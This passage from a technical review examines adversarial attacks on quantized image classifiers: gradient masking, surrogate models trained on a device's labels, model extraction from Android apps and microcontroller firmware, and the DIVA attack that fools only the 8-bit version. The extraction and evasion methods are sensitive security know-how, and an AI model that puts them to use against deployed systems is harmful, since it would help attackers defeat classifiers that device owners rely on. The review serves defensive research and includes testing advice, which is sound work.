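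Carlini and Wagner's attack handles the rounding with the straight-through estimator, a technique borrowed from training. The forward pass rounds as usual, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if the values had not been rounded. The resulting gradient is approximate, but good enough to find adversarial examples.

When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, the ZOO attack reduced accuracy to zero at every precision, and the other attacks worked about as well as they did at full precision. So the masking came from rounding the activations, and networks for microcontrollers round both activations and weights.

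The one-bit network's 66% under FGSM resembles results that earlier researchers took as a sign of robustness. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, examined this apparent robustness in larger binary networks. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using 20-step PGD with a cap of eight grey levels, repeated from 20 random starting points.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
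|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

An accuracy of 78.01% at this attack strength would be remarkable for an undefended network. Gupta and Ajanthan suspected gradient masking and ran several checks. More PGD steps did not improve the attack on the binary networks, although they should have. Examples transferred from a full-precision network did more damage than PGD on the binary network itself, the same reversal as with the Square Attack on the 8-bit microcontroller network. Raising the cap showed no sign of masking, so relying on that check alone would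 have been misleading.

One cause they identify is that the correct class's score rounds to exactly 1, which makes the gradient zero. The same rounding may have stalled FGSM on some of the Raspberry Pi's digits. With only two classes, for example, if the correct class's logit is 20 higher than the other's, its score is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1.

Multiplying all logits by a positive number β before computing the scores fixes this. With β = 0.1, the lead of 20 becomes 2, the score becomes 0.88, and the attack has a usable gradient. The logits stay in the same order, so the network's labels don't change. If β is too small, the gradient shrinks towards zero again, so Gupta and Ajanthan give two methods for choosing it. One sets β from how strongly the logits respond to the pixels on average, then ensures that the correct class's score is not too close to 1. The other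 picks the β at which the gradient is most sensitive to small changes in the picture. With this correction, gradient attacks on the binary networks succeeded almost every time.

In networks where only the weights are coarse, Bernhard and colleagues found no masking, while Gupta and Ajanthan found a lot of it. Differences in logit size may explain this. Bernhard and colleagues mention that the logits of their weight-only networks varied about as much as those of the full-precision network, so the scores should have been no more likely to round to 1. Gupta and Ajanthan used different networks and a different method of training binary weights, which could well have produced larger logits.

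Neither study tested 8-bit networks converted after training, and scaling the logits cannot remove the flat steps caused by rounding activations. But Gupta and Ajanthan's correction also made attacks on ordinary floating-point networks more successful. Overconfident scores can therefore hide gradients without any quantization, which may be why 70.20% of the slopes in Costa and Pinto's full-precision CIFAR-10 network were already zero.

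## Attacking a microcontroller's classifier through a copy trained on its answers

Rounding protects 8-bit networks mainly against attackers who can only query the device. Huckelberry and colleagues got around this protection using labels alone. They fed images to a microcontroller, recorded the label it gave each one, and trained a second network to reproduce those labels. This surrogate runs in ordinary floating point, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. They then used FGSM and PGD to compute adversarial examples on the surrogate and transferred them to the device. Others had long used this two-step method against full-precision networks.

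### What the attacker needs

The attacker has temporary physical access to the device but sees only the labels it outputs. They know that the network uses 8-bit integers, but not its architecture or weights.

The attacker also has unlabelled pictures of the kind the network was trained on, which is the most generous assumption. In the experiment, the 50,000 queries came from the training sets themselves. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so the attacker used all of them. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that someone attacking a person-detecting doorbell could collect pictures from well-known public datasets. That is plausible if the manufacturer trained on those datasets, but less so if it took its own photographs. Copycat CNN, the extraction method used here, was presented as working with random unlabelled pictures, but this experiment doesn't test that.

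Using the training pictures also makes it hard to tell how much the device's answers contributed. CIFAR-10 comes with correct labels, and networks usually classify their training pictures more accurately than new ones, so for most queries the device probably returned a label that the attacker could have looked up. A surrogate trained on the public labels, without any queries, might have worked nearly as well, but Huckelberry and colleagues did not try this.

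The surrogates were standard networks already trained on ImageNet, then trained on the device's answers for ten passes through the data. The table shows each surrogate's accuracy and its fidelity, which is the paper's term for how often it agreed with its 8-bit target.

| Task | Surrogate | Agreement with target | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 83.8% | 84.4% |
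| Visual Wake Words | ResNet-50 | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| Visual Wake Words | MobileNetV1 | 82.1% | 72.0% |

The Visual Wake Words surrogates agree with the target far more often than they are right. With only two classes, networks that are both wrong about a picture must give the same answer, so the share of errors they have in common can be calculated from these figures. The target misclassified 14.4% of the pictures. The surrogate in the last row must have repeated about 85% of those errors, while misclassifying only 18% of the pictures the target got right. Either it learned the target's mistakes or the same pictures are difficult for both networks.

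### How far accuracy fell

Huckelberry and colleagues computed adversarial examples from 1,000 test images with an attack strength of 8/255, or eight grey levels. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate for CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV1 for Visual Wake Words. They also repeated the whole procedure on full-precision versions of the targets.

| Target | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
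| CIFAR-10, full precision | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
| Visual Wake Words, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Visual Wake Words, full precision | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD made the 8-bit network misclassify more than half of the images it had previously classified correctly. On Visual Wake Words, neither attack lowered the network's accuracy by more than 13 percentage points.

Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with two classes has a simpler decision boundary, so a picture has to be changed more to cross it. Costa and Pinto's results contradict this, since changes of one grey level fooled their 8-bit Visual Wake Words network on nearly every picture. The surrogate is a likelier cause, because it was right on only 72% of the pictures in a task where guessing gives about 50%, and it was trained on only half of the target's training set, or 50,000 pictures. Huckelberry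 and colleagues also mention that a yes-or-no answer gives the surrogate less information than one of ten labels.

### Why an imperfect copy is enough

A surrogate that disagrees with its target on one image in six can still produce effective adversarial examples. Its weights can differ from the target's as long as its gradients point in roughly the same direction.

An attacker can compensate for an inaccurate copy with a larger perturbation, as the made-up classifier with 784 pixels illustrates. Its weights were all +0.01 or −0.01, and its label flipped once the attack had reduced the gap between the logits by 2.0. Suppose the attacker's copy has the correct sign for 80% of the weights. FGSM on the copy then moves 80% of the pixels in the useful direction and 20% in the wrong one, for a net effect of 60%. At ε = 0.3 the gap shrinks by 1.41 instead of 2.35, so the label does not change. Ignoring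 clipping, it flips at an ε of 0.43 instead of 0.26. With only 60% of the signs correct, the attack would still reduce the gap by 0.47 at ε = 0.3, more than five times the typical effect of random noise of the same size.

Real surrogates can succeed even when their gradients align only weakly with the target's. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared the gradients of a full-precision ResNet-34 with those of 16 target networks of various designs and precisions. The average cosine similarity was 0.118, far above the roughly 0.003 typical of two random directions in a space with 150,000 dimensions. Adversarial examples computed on the ResNet-34 fooled seven ordinary ImageNet networks 58.2% of the time on average, at an ε of 16/255.

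This measurement is another reason to doubt the similarity of 0.00 that Costa and Pinto reported between a network and its own 16-bit version, because even networks of completely different designs were more similar than that.

### Why one step can transfer better than many

On the 8-bit Visual Wake Words network, FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. PGD is better at raising the surrogate's loss, but this helps only if the target's loss rises too.

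FGSM follows the surrogate's slopes at the original picture, which probably reflect patterns that both networks have learned. PGD recomputes the slopes after each step, so its later steps can follow bends in the surrogate's decision boundary that the target doesn't have. When they do, the adversarial example overfits to the surrogate. FGSM also tends to change the picture more in total, which can carry it past the target's boundary even if that lies in a slightly different place from the surrogate's.

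Results from Yang and colleagues indirectly support the overfitting explanation. They compared PGD with MIM, a multi-step attack that uses momentum to keep its direction steadier. On CIFAR-10, examples computed on a ResNet-20 surrogate fooled five other full-precision networks 62.9% of the time with MIM and 57.2% with PGD. With a ResNet-56 surrogate, the figures were 54.4% and 42.8%.

The Visual Wake Words result is weak evidence that FGSM's single step transfers better than PGD's several. FGSM led by 2.3 percentage points on the 8-bit network, but PGD led by 1.1 on the full-precision network. Each accuracy was about 75%, measured on 1,000 pictures, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so chance could account for both leads. Huckelberry and colleagues don't report how many steps PGD took. On CIFAR-10, where the surrogate was better, PGD was clearly stronger, by 12 points.

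### Hours of queries on three boards

Huckelberry and colleagues estimated how long an attacker would need to query three ST Nucleo boards. They compared their method with the Square Attack. These are the hours for CIFAR-10:

| Board | Surrogate | Square, L∞ | Square, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 | 67.8 | 135.6 |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 | 35.3 | 70.6 |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 18.5 |

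The attack times are estimates rather than measurements of complete attacks. Each is the average time per query, measured over 1,000 queries on that board, multiplied by the number of queries the attack would need. A query takes about a quarter of a second on the slowest board and about a thirtieth of a second on the fastest. The fastest board is limited by its image sensor, which captures 30 frames a second, so a faster chip would not shorten the attack. The estimates exclude training the surrogate, which the attacker can do elsewhere after returning the device.

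The Square figures assume 1,000 pictures, with 1,000 queries each for the L∞ version and 2,000 for the L2 version. Those are the most queries Costa and Pinto allowed. The attack stops as soon as a label flips, so the real total would be lower, though probably not by much for the L∞ version. In Costa and Pinto's test, 82.3% of the pictures kept their correct label and so used every query. At that rate, the attack would still take at least 56 of the 67.8 hours.

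The surrogate method is 20 or 40 times faster because it uses a twentieth or a fortieth of the queries. For Visual Wake Words on the slowest board, the paper's text reports a 30.8-fold speedup over the Square Attack, but this comes from dividing the CIFAR-10 time of 67.8 hours by 2.2. Using the paper's Visual Wake Words time of 43.9 hours instead gives a ratio of 20.

This advantage also depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. A direct attack that takes 1,000 queries per picture uses 50,000 queries for 50 pictures, the same number as training the surrogate. For a single picture, the direct attack is much quicker. The surrogate is worthwhile when the attacker needs many adversarial examples or wants to use them against other units that run the same network.

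The Square Attack needs class scores, so it would not work on a device that reveals only labels. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA need only labels, and in Costa and Pinto's tests both reduced the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network's accuracy well below the 38.0% that remained after the surrogate attack. However, their largest change to a pixel averaged about 20 grey levels, while the surrogate attack was capped at eight. On Visual Wake Words, both label-only attacks failed completely, and the surrogate attack was the only one that worked without scores.

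### Is the weakness specific to quantized hardware?

The results of Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that their attack does not exploit vulnerabilities specific to quantized hardware, although they claim it does. PGD lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network by 47.3 percentage points and that of the full-precision one by 44.6. The difference is small for a test with 1,000 pictures, especially as the researchers trained a separate surrogate for each target. They also note that the curves for the two precisions largely overlap.

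The claim rests on a comparison with other attacks. The surrogate attack was better than every score-based attack against the 8-bit network, but worse than all of them except the L2 version of Square against the full-precision network. The surrogate attack performed about the same on both networks, while the score-based attacks became much stronger at full precision. The comparison therefore shows the gradient masking that Costa and Pinto had already observed, but not that quantization created the weakness the surrogate attack exploits.

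The paper's explanation is that the surrogate method treats the target as quantized even when it isn't, and is therefore suboptimal. This makes sense if it means only that an attacker doesn't need a surrogate when a direct attack works. It gives no reason to think that 8-bit networks are easier to fool through a surrogate.

The comparison was also uneven because Huckelberry and colleagues took the results for the other attacks from Costa and Pinto, who used the same benchmark but whose networks had higher clean accuracy. It was 87.5% instead of 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% instead of 86.1% on Visual Wake Words. Costa and Pinto's Square L∞ attack could change each pixel value by 0.015, less than half of the 0.031 (eight grey levels) allowed to the surrogate attack. The perturbations of their Square L2 attack had an average L2 size of 0.75, while changing all 3,072 values by eight grey levels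 gives 1.74. Part of the surrogate attack's lead may come from its larger perturbations.

The comparison also leaves out the much stronger transfer attacks of Costa and Pinto, who assumed that the attacker already had the original network. AutoAttack examples computed on their full-precision CIFAR-10 network left the 8-bit version with 9.8% accuracy, at an eighth of the cap allowed to the surrogate attack. The two studies used different attacks and networks, but the gap suggests that the original network is far more useful to an attacker than a copy trained on its answers.

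### Does a low-precision surrogate work better?

Huckelberry and colleagues used full-precision surrogates. Yang and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer better from a surrogate that uses 2-bit numbers. They computed the examples on full-precision and 2-bit versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using ImageNet photographs and an ε of 16/255. The table shows the attack success rates against targets at 8 bits, the precision most relevant to microcontrollers.

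| Surrogate → 8-bit target | 32-bit surrogate | 2-bit surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-18 | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-34 | 99.2% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 88.3% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-18 → ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 81.0% |

If the surrogate and the target have the same architecture, the 32-bit surrogate is clearly better. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't know the architecture should use a 2-bit surrogate, because its average success rate across all target precisions is higher. The advantage is large for 2-bit targets, where attacks between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 rise from 80.6% to 95.3% success in one direction and from 78.2% to 89.2% in the other. For 8-bit targets, the 2-bit surrogate gains 4.1 percentage points in one direction but loses 1.1 when a ResNet-18 surrogate is used against a ResNet-34 target. The paper's text wrongly states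 that the 2-bit ResNet-18 does better against every ResNet-34 target below 32 bits.

Yang and colleagues' quantization aware attack (QAA) uses a single surrogate with 2-bit weights. Its activations switch between 2-bit and full precision, first during one extra pass of training and then at every step of the attack. An adversarial example must therefore work at both precisions, which makes it less likely to overfit to one.

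QAA was also tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the attack strength used in the microcontroller experiment. PGD was run against eleven quantized networks of 1 to 8 bits, and its average success rate was 56.0% with an ordinary ResNet-20 surrogate and 79.0% with QAA. With ResNet-56, QAA raised the average from 42.5% to 81.4%. These surrogates were trained on the dataset's labels rather than a device's answers, so the gain may be different for a stolen copy.

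The researchers explain the gain partly by the shape of the surrogate's loss around the adversarial example. If the loss has a narrow peak there, even a slightly different network may have a low loss for the same picture, whereas a small difference matters less on a broad plateau. They measured sharpness as the largest fall in loss when each input value changed by at most 0.0005, as a percentage of one plus the lowest loss found. For ResNet-34, sharpness was 71.8 at full precision, 25.6 at 2 bits and 27.5 with QAA. Flatness cannot be the whole explanation, since QAA transferred better than the plain 2-bit network without being flatter at this distance.

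### When the attacker can simply copy the model

An attacker who can read the model file can copy it without any queries. This is often possible with phone apps, because developers ship the model to every user. According to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attackers can search the app's files for the model, read it from memory while the app is running, or infer it from side effects of the computation. *SoK* also names the usual file formats, such as .tflite for LiteRT and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML, which make a model easier to recognise.

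*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) explains the first route in more detail. The attacker unpacks the app's installation file with a standard tool, searches for text strings typical of machine-learning frameworks to identify apps that contain a model, and scans the relevant folders to find the model file. For a TensorFlow Lite model, two ordinary function calls then show what inputs it takes and what outputs it gives.

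*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that one group of researchers analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Extraction from the apps' files succeeded for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of unique ones. The review also describes DeMistify, a tool that writes scripts to run an app's model even when the app checks for a licence. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%).

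Encryption often fails to prevent extraction. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an older study by Sun and colleagues, which found that 41% of machine-learning apps did not protect their models at all. Among the apps that did, 66% still had models that the researchers could extract. In total, about 80% of the apps had models that were either unprotected or extractable. This is close to DeMistify's success rate, although that rate measures reusing a model through its app, which is not quite the same as possessing its weights.

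An extracted model is often quantized, but the file also contains the scales and zero-points needed to convert it back to floating point. Attackers may not need the file if the developer adapted a public model. *NeuroDeX* mentions an attack that compares models from Android apps with those on TensorFlow Hub, a public collection of trained networks. Attackers can use a close match as a surrogate without any queries.

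Users cannot simply download a microcontroller's firmware from an app store, and there seems to be no comparable count for these devices. *TinyML Security* (2024) describes how someone with the device could read the firmware through a debugging port or by copying the flash memory directly. An SD card reader is enough to copy one type of storage, eMMC. ST's chips offer a setting called readout protection, which at its highest level blocks debugging ports from accessing the flash and working memory but still allows firmware updates. This setting cannot prevent the surrogate attack, which uses only the camera input and the label.

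## A pineapple labelled as a cairn by the quantized model only

*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIVA, short for "differential evasive attack", which alters an image so that a quantized network mislabels it while the original full-precision network still labels it correctly. An attacker who uses a surrogate, by contrast, wants the surrogate and the target to make the same mistake. DIVA exploits the fact that the quantized and full-precision versions already disagree on some unaltered pictures.

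### What an average of two points hides

Hao and colleagues converted three ImageNet networks to 8-bit integers with quantization-aware training and compared each with its full-precision original on unaltered photographs.

| Network | Full precision | 8-bit | Right only at full precision | Right only at 8 bits | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
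| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

The counts imply a test set of about 30,000 photographs. ResNet50 lost 1,510 correct labels, or 7.0% of those the full-precision network had right, and gained 925. The net loss of 585 lowered its accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. A developer who checks only accuracy sees this net loss but not how many labels changed in each direction.

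The last column understates the disagreement between the two versions, because it counts only photographs on which exactly one version is right. If one version labels a pineapple "cairn" and the other "artichoke", the photograph isn't counted, because both are wrong. Both versions of ResNet50 were wrong on about 7,400 photographs, and they probably gave different labels to some of them.

Part of the disagreement may come from training rather than rounding. Hao and colleagues trained each network for two more passes after adding the rounding, and found that further passes made the two versions disagree more without raising accuracy. They did not give a full-precision copy the same extra training, which would have shown how much disagreement training produces by itself. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) describes a way to avoid this problem when studying pruning. It compares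 groups of networks and counts a picture only if the most common label among the pruned networks differs from the most common one among the unpruned networks.

Language models show the same pattern. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), the 8-bit copy of a small model was about as accurate as the original (49.5% compared with 49.6%) but answered 5.0% of the questions differently. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes "flips" and reports significant numbers of them for almost every quantization method, although accuracy mostly changed by no more than 1%.

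Two versions of a network can also agree on a label while relying on different parts of the picture. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) mapped which parts mattered by slightly altering each picture many times and watching the output. They then correlated the maps of the full-precision and 8-bit versions. The average correlation was 0.987 for DenseNet161 but only 0.228 for EfficientNet-B0, even though the latter stayed competitive in accuracy. EfficientNet-B0 might therefore give an attacker more differences to exploit.

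### Pictures that lie between two boundaries

Suppose a straight line leads from a photograph of a pineapple into the region for "cairn". It crosses the quantized network's decision boundary at a distance of 0.97 and the full-precision network's boundary at 1.00. The quantized network labels any picture between those two points a cairn, while the full-precision network labels it a pineapple. In other places the boundaries come in the opposite order, and only the full-precision network misclassifies a picture between them. Few ordinary photographs fall into these thin gaps, but an attacker can alter a picture so that it does.

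An ordinary attack tends to overshoot the strip, as the made-up classifier with 784 weights shows. Suppose rounding changes the size of half its weights from 0.01 to 0.011 and the other half to 0.009, and both versions start with a gap of 2.0 between the logits. FGSM with ε = 0.3 lowers both gaps by 2.35, so both versions mislabel the picture. If the attacker instead moves the pixels with enlarged weights by 0.3 and the others by only 0.205, the full-precision gap falls by 1.98 and the quantized gap by 2.02, so only the quantized version changes its label.

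Hao and colleagues saw something similar inside a ResNet50 that classified MNIST digits. They attacked 1,000 zeros so that the quantized version would classify them as twos. In the last hidden layer, the attack moved the zeros towards the twos in both versions, but less far in the full-precision one, which still labelled most of them as zeros.

### Lowering one score while holding up the other

DIVA searches for the permitted perturbation that maximises

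full-precision score of the original class − c × quantized score of the original class

The constant c, 1 by default, sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the quantized network. DIVA follows the gradient of this difference just as PGD follows the gradient of the loss, with the same cap on how much each pixel value can change.

For the unaltered image, the full-precision network gave "pineapple" 100.0% and the quantized network gave it 98.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. After the attack, the full-precision network still gave "pineapple" 76.1%, but the quantized network gave "cairn" 79.2%. That left at most 20.8% for "pineapple", so the difference grew to at least 55 percentage points.

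DIVA and PGD make the same change at many pixels. Suppose that raising one pixel's value lowers the pineapple score with a slope of −0.5 in the quantized network and −0.3 in the full-precision one. Both attacks raise that value. At another pixel, the two slopes might be swapped. PGD would raise this value too, because that still lowers the quantized network's pineapple score. DIVA would lower it, because that raises the pineapple score more in the full-precision network than in the quantized one.

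The relative influence of the two networks changes during the attack. The full-precision score starts very close to 1, where its slope is almost zero, so it has little effect on the first steps, and DIVA starts out much like PGD on the quantized network. As the full-precision score begins to fall, its slope grows and the steps start to counteract the fall. Once the quantized score for "pineapple" is close to zero, its slope vanishes as well, and the remaining steps mostly restore the full-precision score.

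The pineapple was also an easier target than it appears from its scores. A score of 98.5% means odds of about 66 to 1, while a score that rounds to 100.0% means odds of about 2,000 to 1 or more. The quantized network's confidence in the pineapple label was therefore much lower before the attack.

### How often only the quantized network is wrong

For the main test, Hao and colleagues chose 3,000 photographs that all the networks labelled correctly. They capped the change at eight grey levels (ε = 8/255) and ran 20 steps of one level each. The table gives the share of photographs that the quantized network mislabelled but the original still labelled correctly. Each range covers the three networks.

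| Attack | What the attacker has | Only the quantized network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | both versions | 92.3% to 97% |
| DIVA | the quantized version and a full-precision surrogate | 71.1% to 96.2% |
| DIVA | surrogates of both versions | 30.3% to 77.2% |
| PGD | the quantized version | 30.2% to 50.9% |

PGD fools the quantized network slightly more often than DIVA does. It succeeded on 98.4% to 98.7% of the photographs, compared with 95.1% to 97.0% for DIVA using both versions. But on ResNet50, the share of photographs that only the quantized network got wrong stopped rising at 40.8% after seven steps of PGD, while DIVA reached 96.9% after eleven. PGD therefore fooled both versions on about 58% of the photographs, and anyone who ran those through the original would see that something was wrong.

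The PGD figures are surprisingly high for an attack that does not try to avoid fooling the original network. In Costa and Pinto's experiment, AutoAttack examples that changed each value by one grey level fooled the full-precision and 8-bit networks about equally often. Costa and Pinto transferred examples from the full-precision network to the 8-bit one, rather than the reverse, and quantized their networks without further training. The extra training in Hao and colleagues' experiment probably made the two versions differ more, so DIVA may work less well on networks that developers quantize after training, as is common on microcontrollers.

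For the second row of the table, the attacker copies the quantized network from a device and trains a full-precision surrogate to imitate it, using 12,811 photographs from ImageNet's training set. When they could, Hao and colleagues initialised the surrogate with TensorFlow's public ImageNet weights, the same weights they had trained a little further to build the original networks. This gave the surrogate a large head start, which an attacker would not have against a network that a manufacturer had trained from scratch.

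When DIVA used surrogates for both versions of the network, its top rate was still higher than PGD's, although PGD had full access to the quantized network. DIVA did worse than PGD on a stricter measure, which requires that the quantized network's wrong label not be among the original network's five highest-scoring classes. It met this requirement for only 17.6% to 21% of the photographs.

### Pruned and adversarially trained networks

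Hao and colleagues also pruned the three networks to a third of their size and quantized some of the pruned networks. In every case, DIVA fooled the compressed network but not the original on at least 97.8% of the photographs. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's than it was on the networks that were only quantized. The pruned networks already disagreed with their originals on 17.1% to 33.5% of unaltered photographs, so it was easier for an attacker to make the two give different answers.

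Adversarial training reduced the effect sharply. Hao and colleagues took a ResNet50 from a public library of adversarially trained networks and quantized it. PGD fooled the quantized version but not the original on 10.5% of the photographs. DIVA did so on 12.8% with c = 5, and its rate was about 10 percentage points higher than PGD's with c = 1.5, the best setting they found. Hao and colleagues suggest that training both versions to withstand the worst permitted change leaves less room between their decision boundaries. PGD still cut the quantized version's accuracy to 22.63%, and DIVA cut it to 21.77%. Most of these attacks fooled both versions, so a check on the original would have revealed them.

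### A server in place of the device

The ImageNet experiments ran on a server with eight Nvidia graphics cards and 376 GB of memory. They used quantized networks from a TensorFlow tool that simulates 8-bit rounding while keeping gradients available.

A test with faces came closer to a real device. Hao and colleagues trained a network to recognise 150 public figures, converted it to an actual 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model, and ran it on a 64-bit ARM processor, the kind that phones use, though in a server with 62 GB of memory. TensorFlow Lite does not provide gradients, so they computed the perturbations on the simulated version and then fed the finished pictures to the TensorFlow Lite model.

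The full-precision face network was 99.4% accurate and the quantized one 99.0%, a smaller gap than in any of the ImageNet pairs. DIVA still made them disagree on 98% of the 450 test pictures. In one example, the quantized network identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with a score of 95.7%, while the full-precision network recognised Cage with 93.4%. A targeted version of the attack added a term that rewards a higher score for a chosen person. For the ten people tested, it could change the label to an average of 8.3 of the 150 identities.

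All these pictures were digital files. A perturbation that has to move an image into a thin strip between two boundaries would probably be hard to preserve when the image is captured by a camera, but Hao and colleagues did not test this.

### Low contrast and noise can separate the versions too

Two versions of a network can also behave differently without an attack. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) tested networks with 4-bit weights on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. The table shows the accuracy of DeiT-s, a small vision transformer (a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another), at the highest severity.

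| Version | Unaltered | Impulse noise | Shot noise | Gaussian noise | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.85% | 32.82% | 30.36% | 33.18% | 39.46% |
| 4-bit weights | 78.94% | 28.92% | 26.30% | 28.88% | 33.84% |
| Difference in points | 0.91 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 4.30 | 5.62 |

Even in these cases, the worst that Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found, the damage to the picture matters far more than the quantization. The change in contrast lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 40 percentage points, and the 4-bit network's by about 5 more.

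Under impulse noise, the two versions of ResNet50 differed by only 0.15 points, but this is weak evidence of how well the network withstands quantization. Storing each weight in four bits should cut the file to about an eighth of its size, but it shrank only from 97.79 to 91.02 MB. Converting the last layer alone would save about that much, so most of the network probably stayed at full precision.

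Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues repair the loss with a small trained correction to the logits. It recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points that DeiT-s had lost under changed contrast. On the barely quantized ResNet50, it added 7.37 points under impulse noise, about fifty times the drop from quantization. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the extra training rather than from undoing the rounding.

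Ordinary image damage may affect the 8-bit and full-precision versions of a network about equally. *CrowdCC* (2026) compares 26 networks that count people in crowds. On one of its four datasets, Gaussian noise raised the average counting error by 49% at full precision and 51% at 8 bits, snow raised it by 54% and 49%, and low light raised it by 36% at both. Counting is a different task from classification, but 8 bits is the precision that most edge devices use.

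A computed perturbation has a far larger effect than any of these corruptions. DIVA fooled the quantized network but not the full-precision one on more than nine in ten photographs, with changes of at most eight grey levels. Under the worst corruption, the two DeiT-s versions differed in accuracy by 5.62 points. That difference may understate how often only the 4-bit network was wrong, because any pictures that only it got right would offset those errors. The share of pictures that only the 4-bit network got wrong must lie between 5.62% and 39.46%, the share that the full-precision network got right. Even the upper limit is less than half of DIVA's rate.

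*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which networks with fewer bits resisted attacks better but natural corruption worse. Gradient masking could explain the better results under attack, because it hinders attacks that rely on gradients. It would not help against corruption such as noise and snow, which does not depend on gradients.

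### Testing the version that ships

Measuring a full-precision network's accuracy, on ordinary or adversarial images, does not guarantee the same accuracy from the version on the device. Hao and colleagues point out that companies often validate and debug only the full-precision original, partly because one network can have thousands of versions. Facebook's models, for example, ran on more than 2,000 kinds of chip. If a user reports a misclassified image, an engineer who runs it through the original may see the correct label and conclude that nothing is wrong.

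Google advises developers who use LiteRT to check the quantized model's accuracy after conversion. In *Accuracy Evaluation*, the chip maker MediaTek has developers measure an object detector's accuracy on a PC and again on the device. Both checks produce averages, which would show ResNet50's net loss of 585 labels but not the 2,435 changes that produced it. NIST recommends that organisations continuously monitor the behaviour of the quantized models they deploy.

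Comparing the two versions picture by picture reveals more and requires no correct labels. Kotla and Gomez (2026), in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, did this for four networks that classified mammograms as malignant or benign. They computed the cosine similarity between the two versions' scores for each picture and set aside the pictures with a similarity below 0.8. The table gives the average accuracy on these pictures.

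| Network | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.1% | 30.7% |
| VGG-16 | 76.8% | 22.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 52.4% | 44.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.5% | 25.5% |

Each row adds up to roughly 100% because a similarity below 0.8 usually means that the two versions gave different labels, and with only two classes, exactly one of them must then be right. The low 8-bit accuracy therefore means that when the versions disagree, the full-precision network is usually right. For Wide ResNet-50, however, it was right only slightly more often than its 8-bit copy.

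The same comparison between the original and quantized models would expose DIVA, which evades a check on the original alone. On unaltered photographs, the two models' scores for the correct class differed by 7.9 percentage points on average. PGD raised the difference to between 18.6 and 25 points, and DIVA raised it to between 56.6 and 72.4. To make the comparison, an engineer would need the suspicious picture and a copy of the exact model on the device.

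Before release, developers can also look for pictures on which a compressed network and its original give different labels. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) presents DFLARE, a tool that searches for such pictures and can distinguish between compressed networks that have almost the same accuracy. Developers can measure adversarial accuracy as in the face experiment, by computing the perturbations on a simulated quantized version, which has gradients, and then running the saved pictures on the real 8-bit model.

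Kotla and Gomez compared the two versions of one trained network on 384 pictures in less than a minute on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a manufacturer could check a thousand versions in under 17 hours, although running them on the actual chips would also require the devices.

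## Road signs misread through a camera

Every attack described so far supplied the perturbed image as a file, so the network received the exact pixel values the attacker had computed. An attacker who can only place something in front of the camera has much less control over those values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether perturbations still work after being printed and photographed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.

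Researchers computed adversarial examples for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and printed them on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the paper. A program used codes in the corners of each page to crop and straighten the pictures before Inception v3 classified them.

The experiment compared three attacks. The first was FGSM. The second was the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does. The third was a targeted attack that moves each picture in small steps towards the class with the lowest score. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy.

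| Attack | ε in grey levels | Attacked, from the file | Attacked, photographed | Unaltered, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
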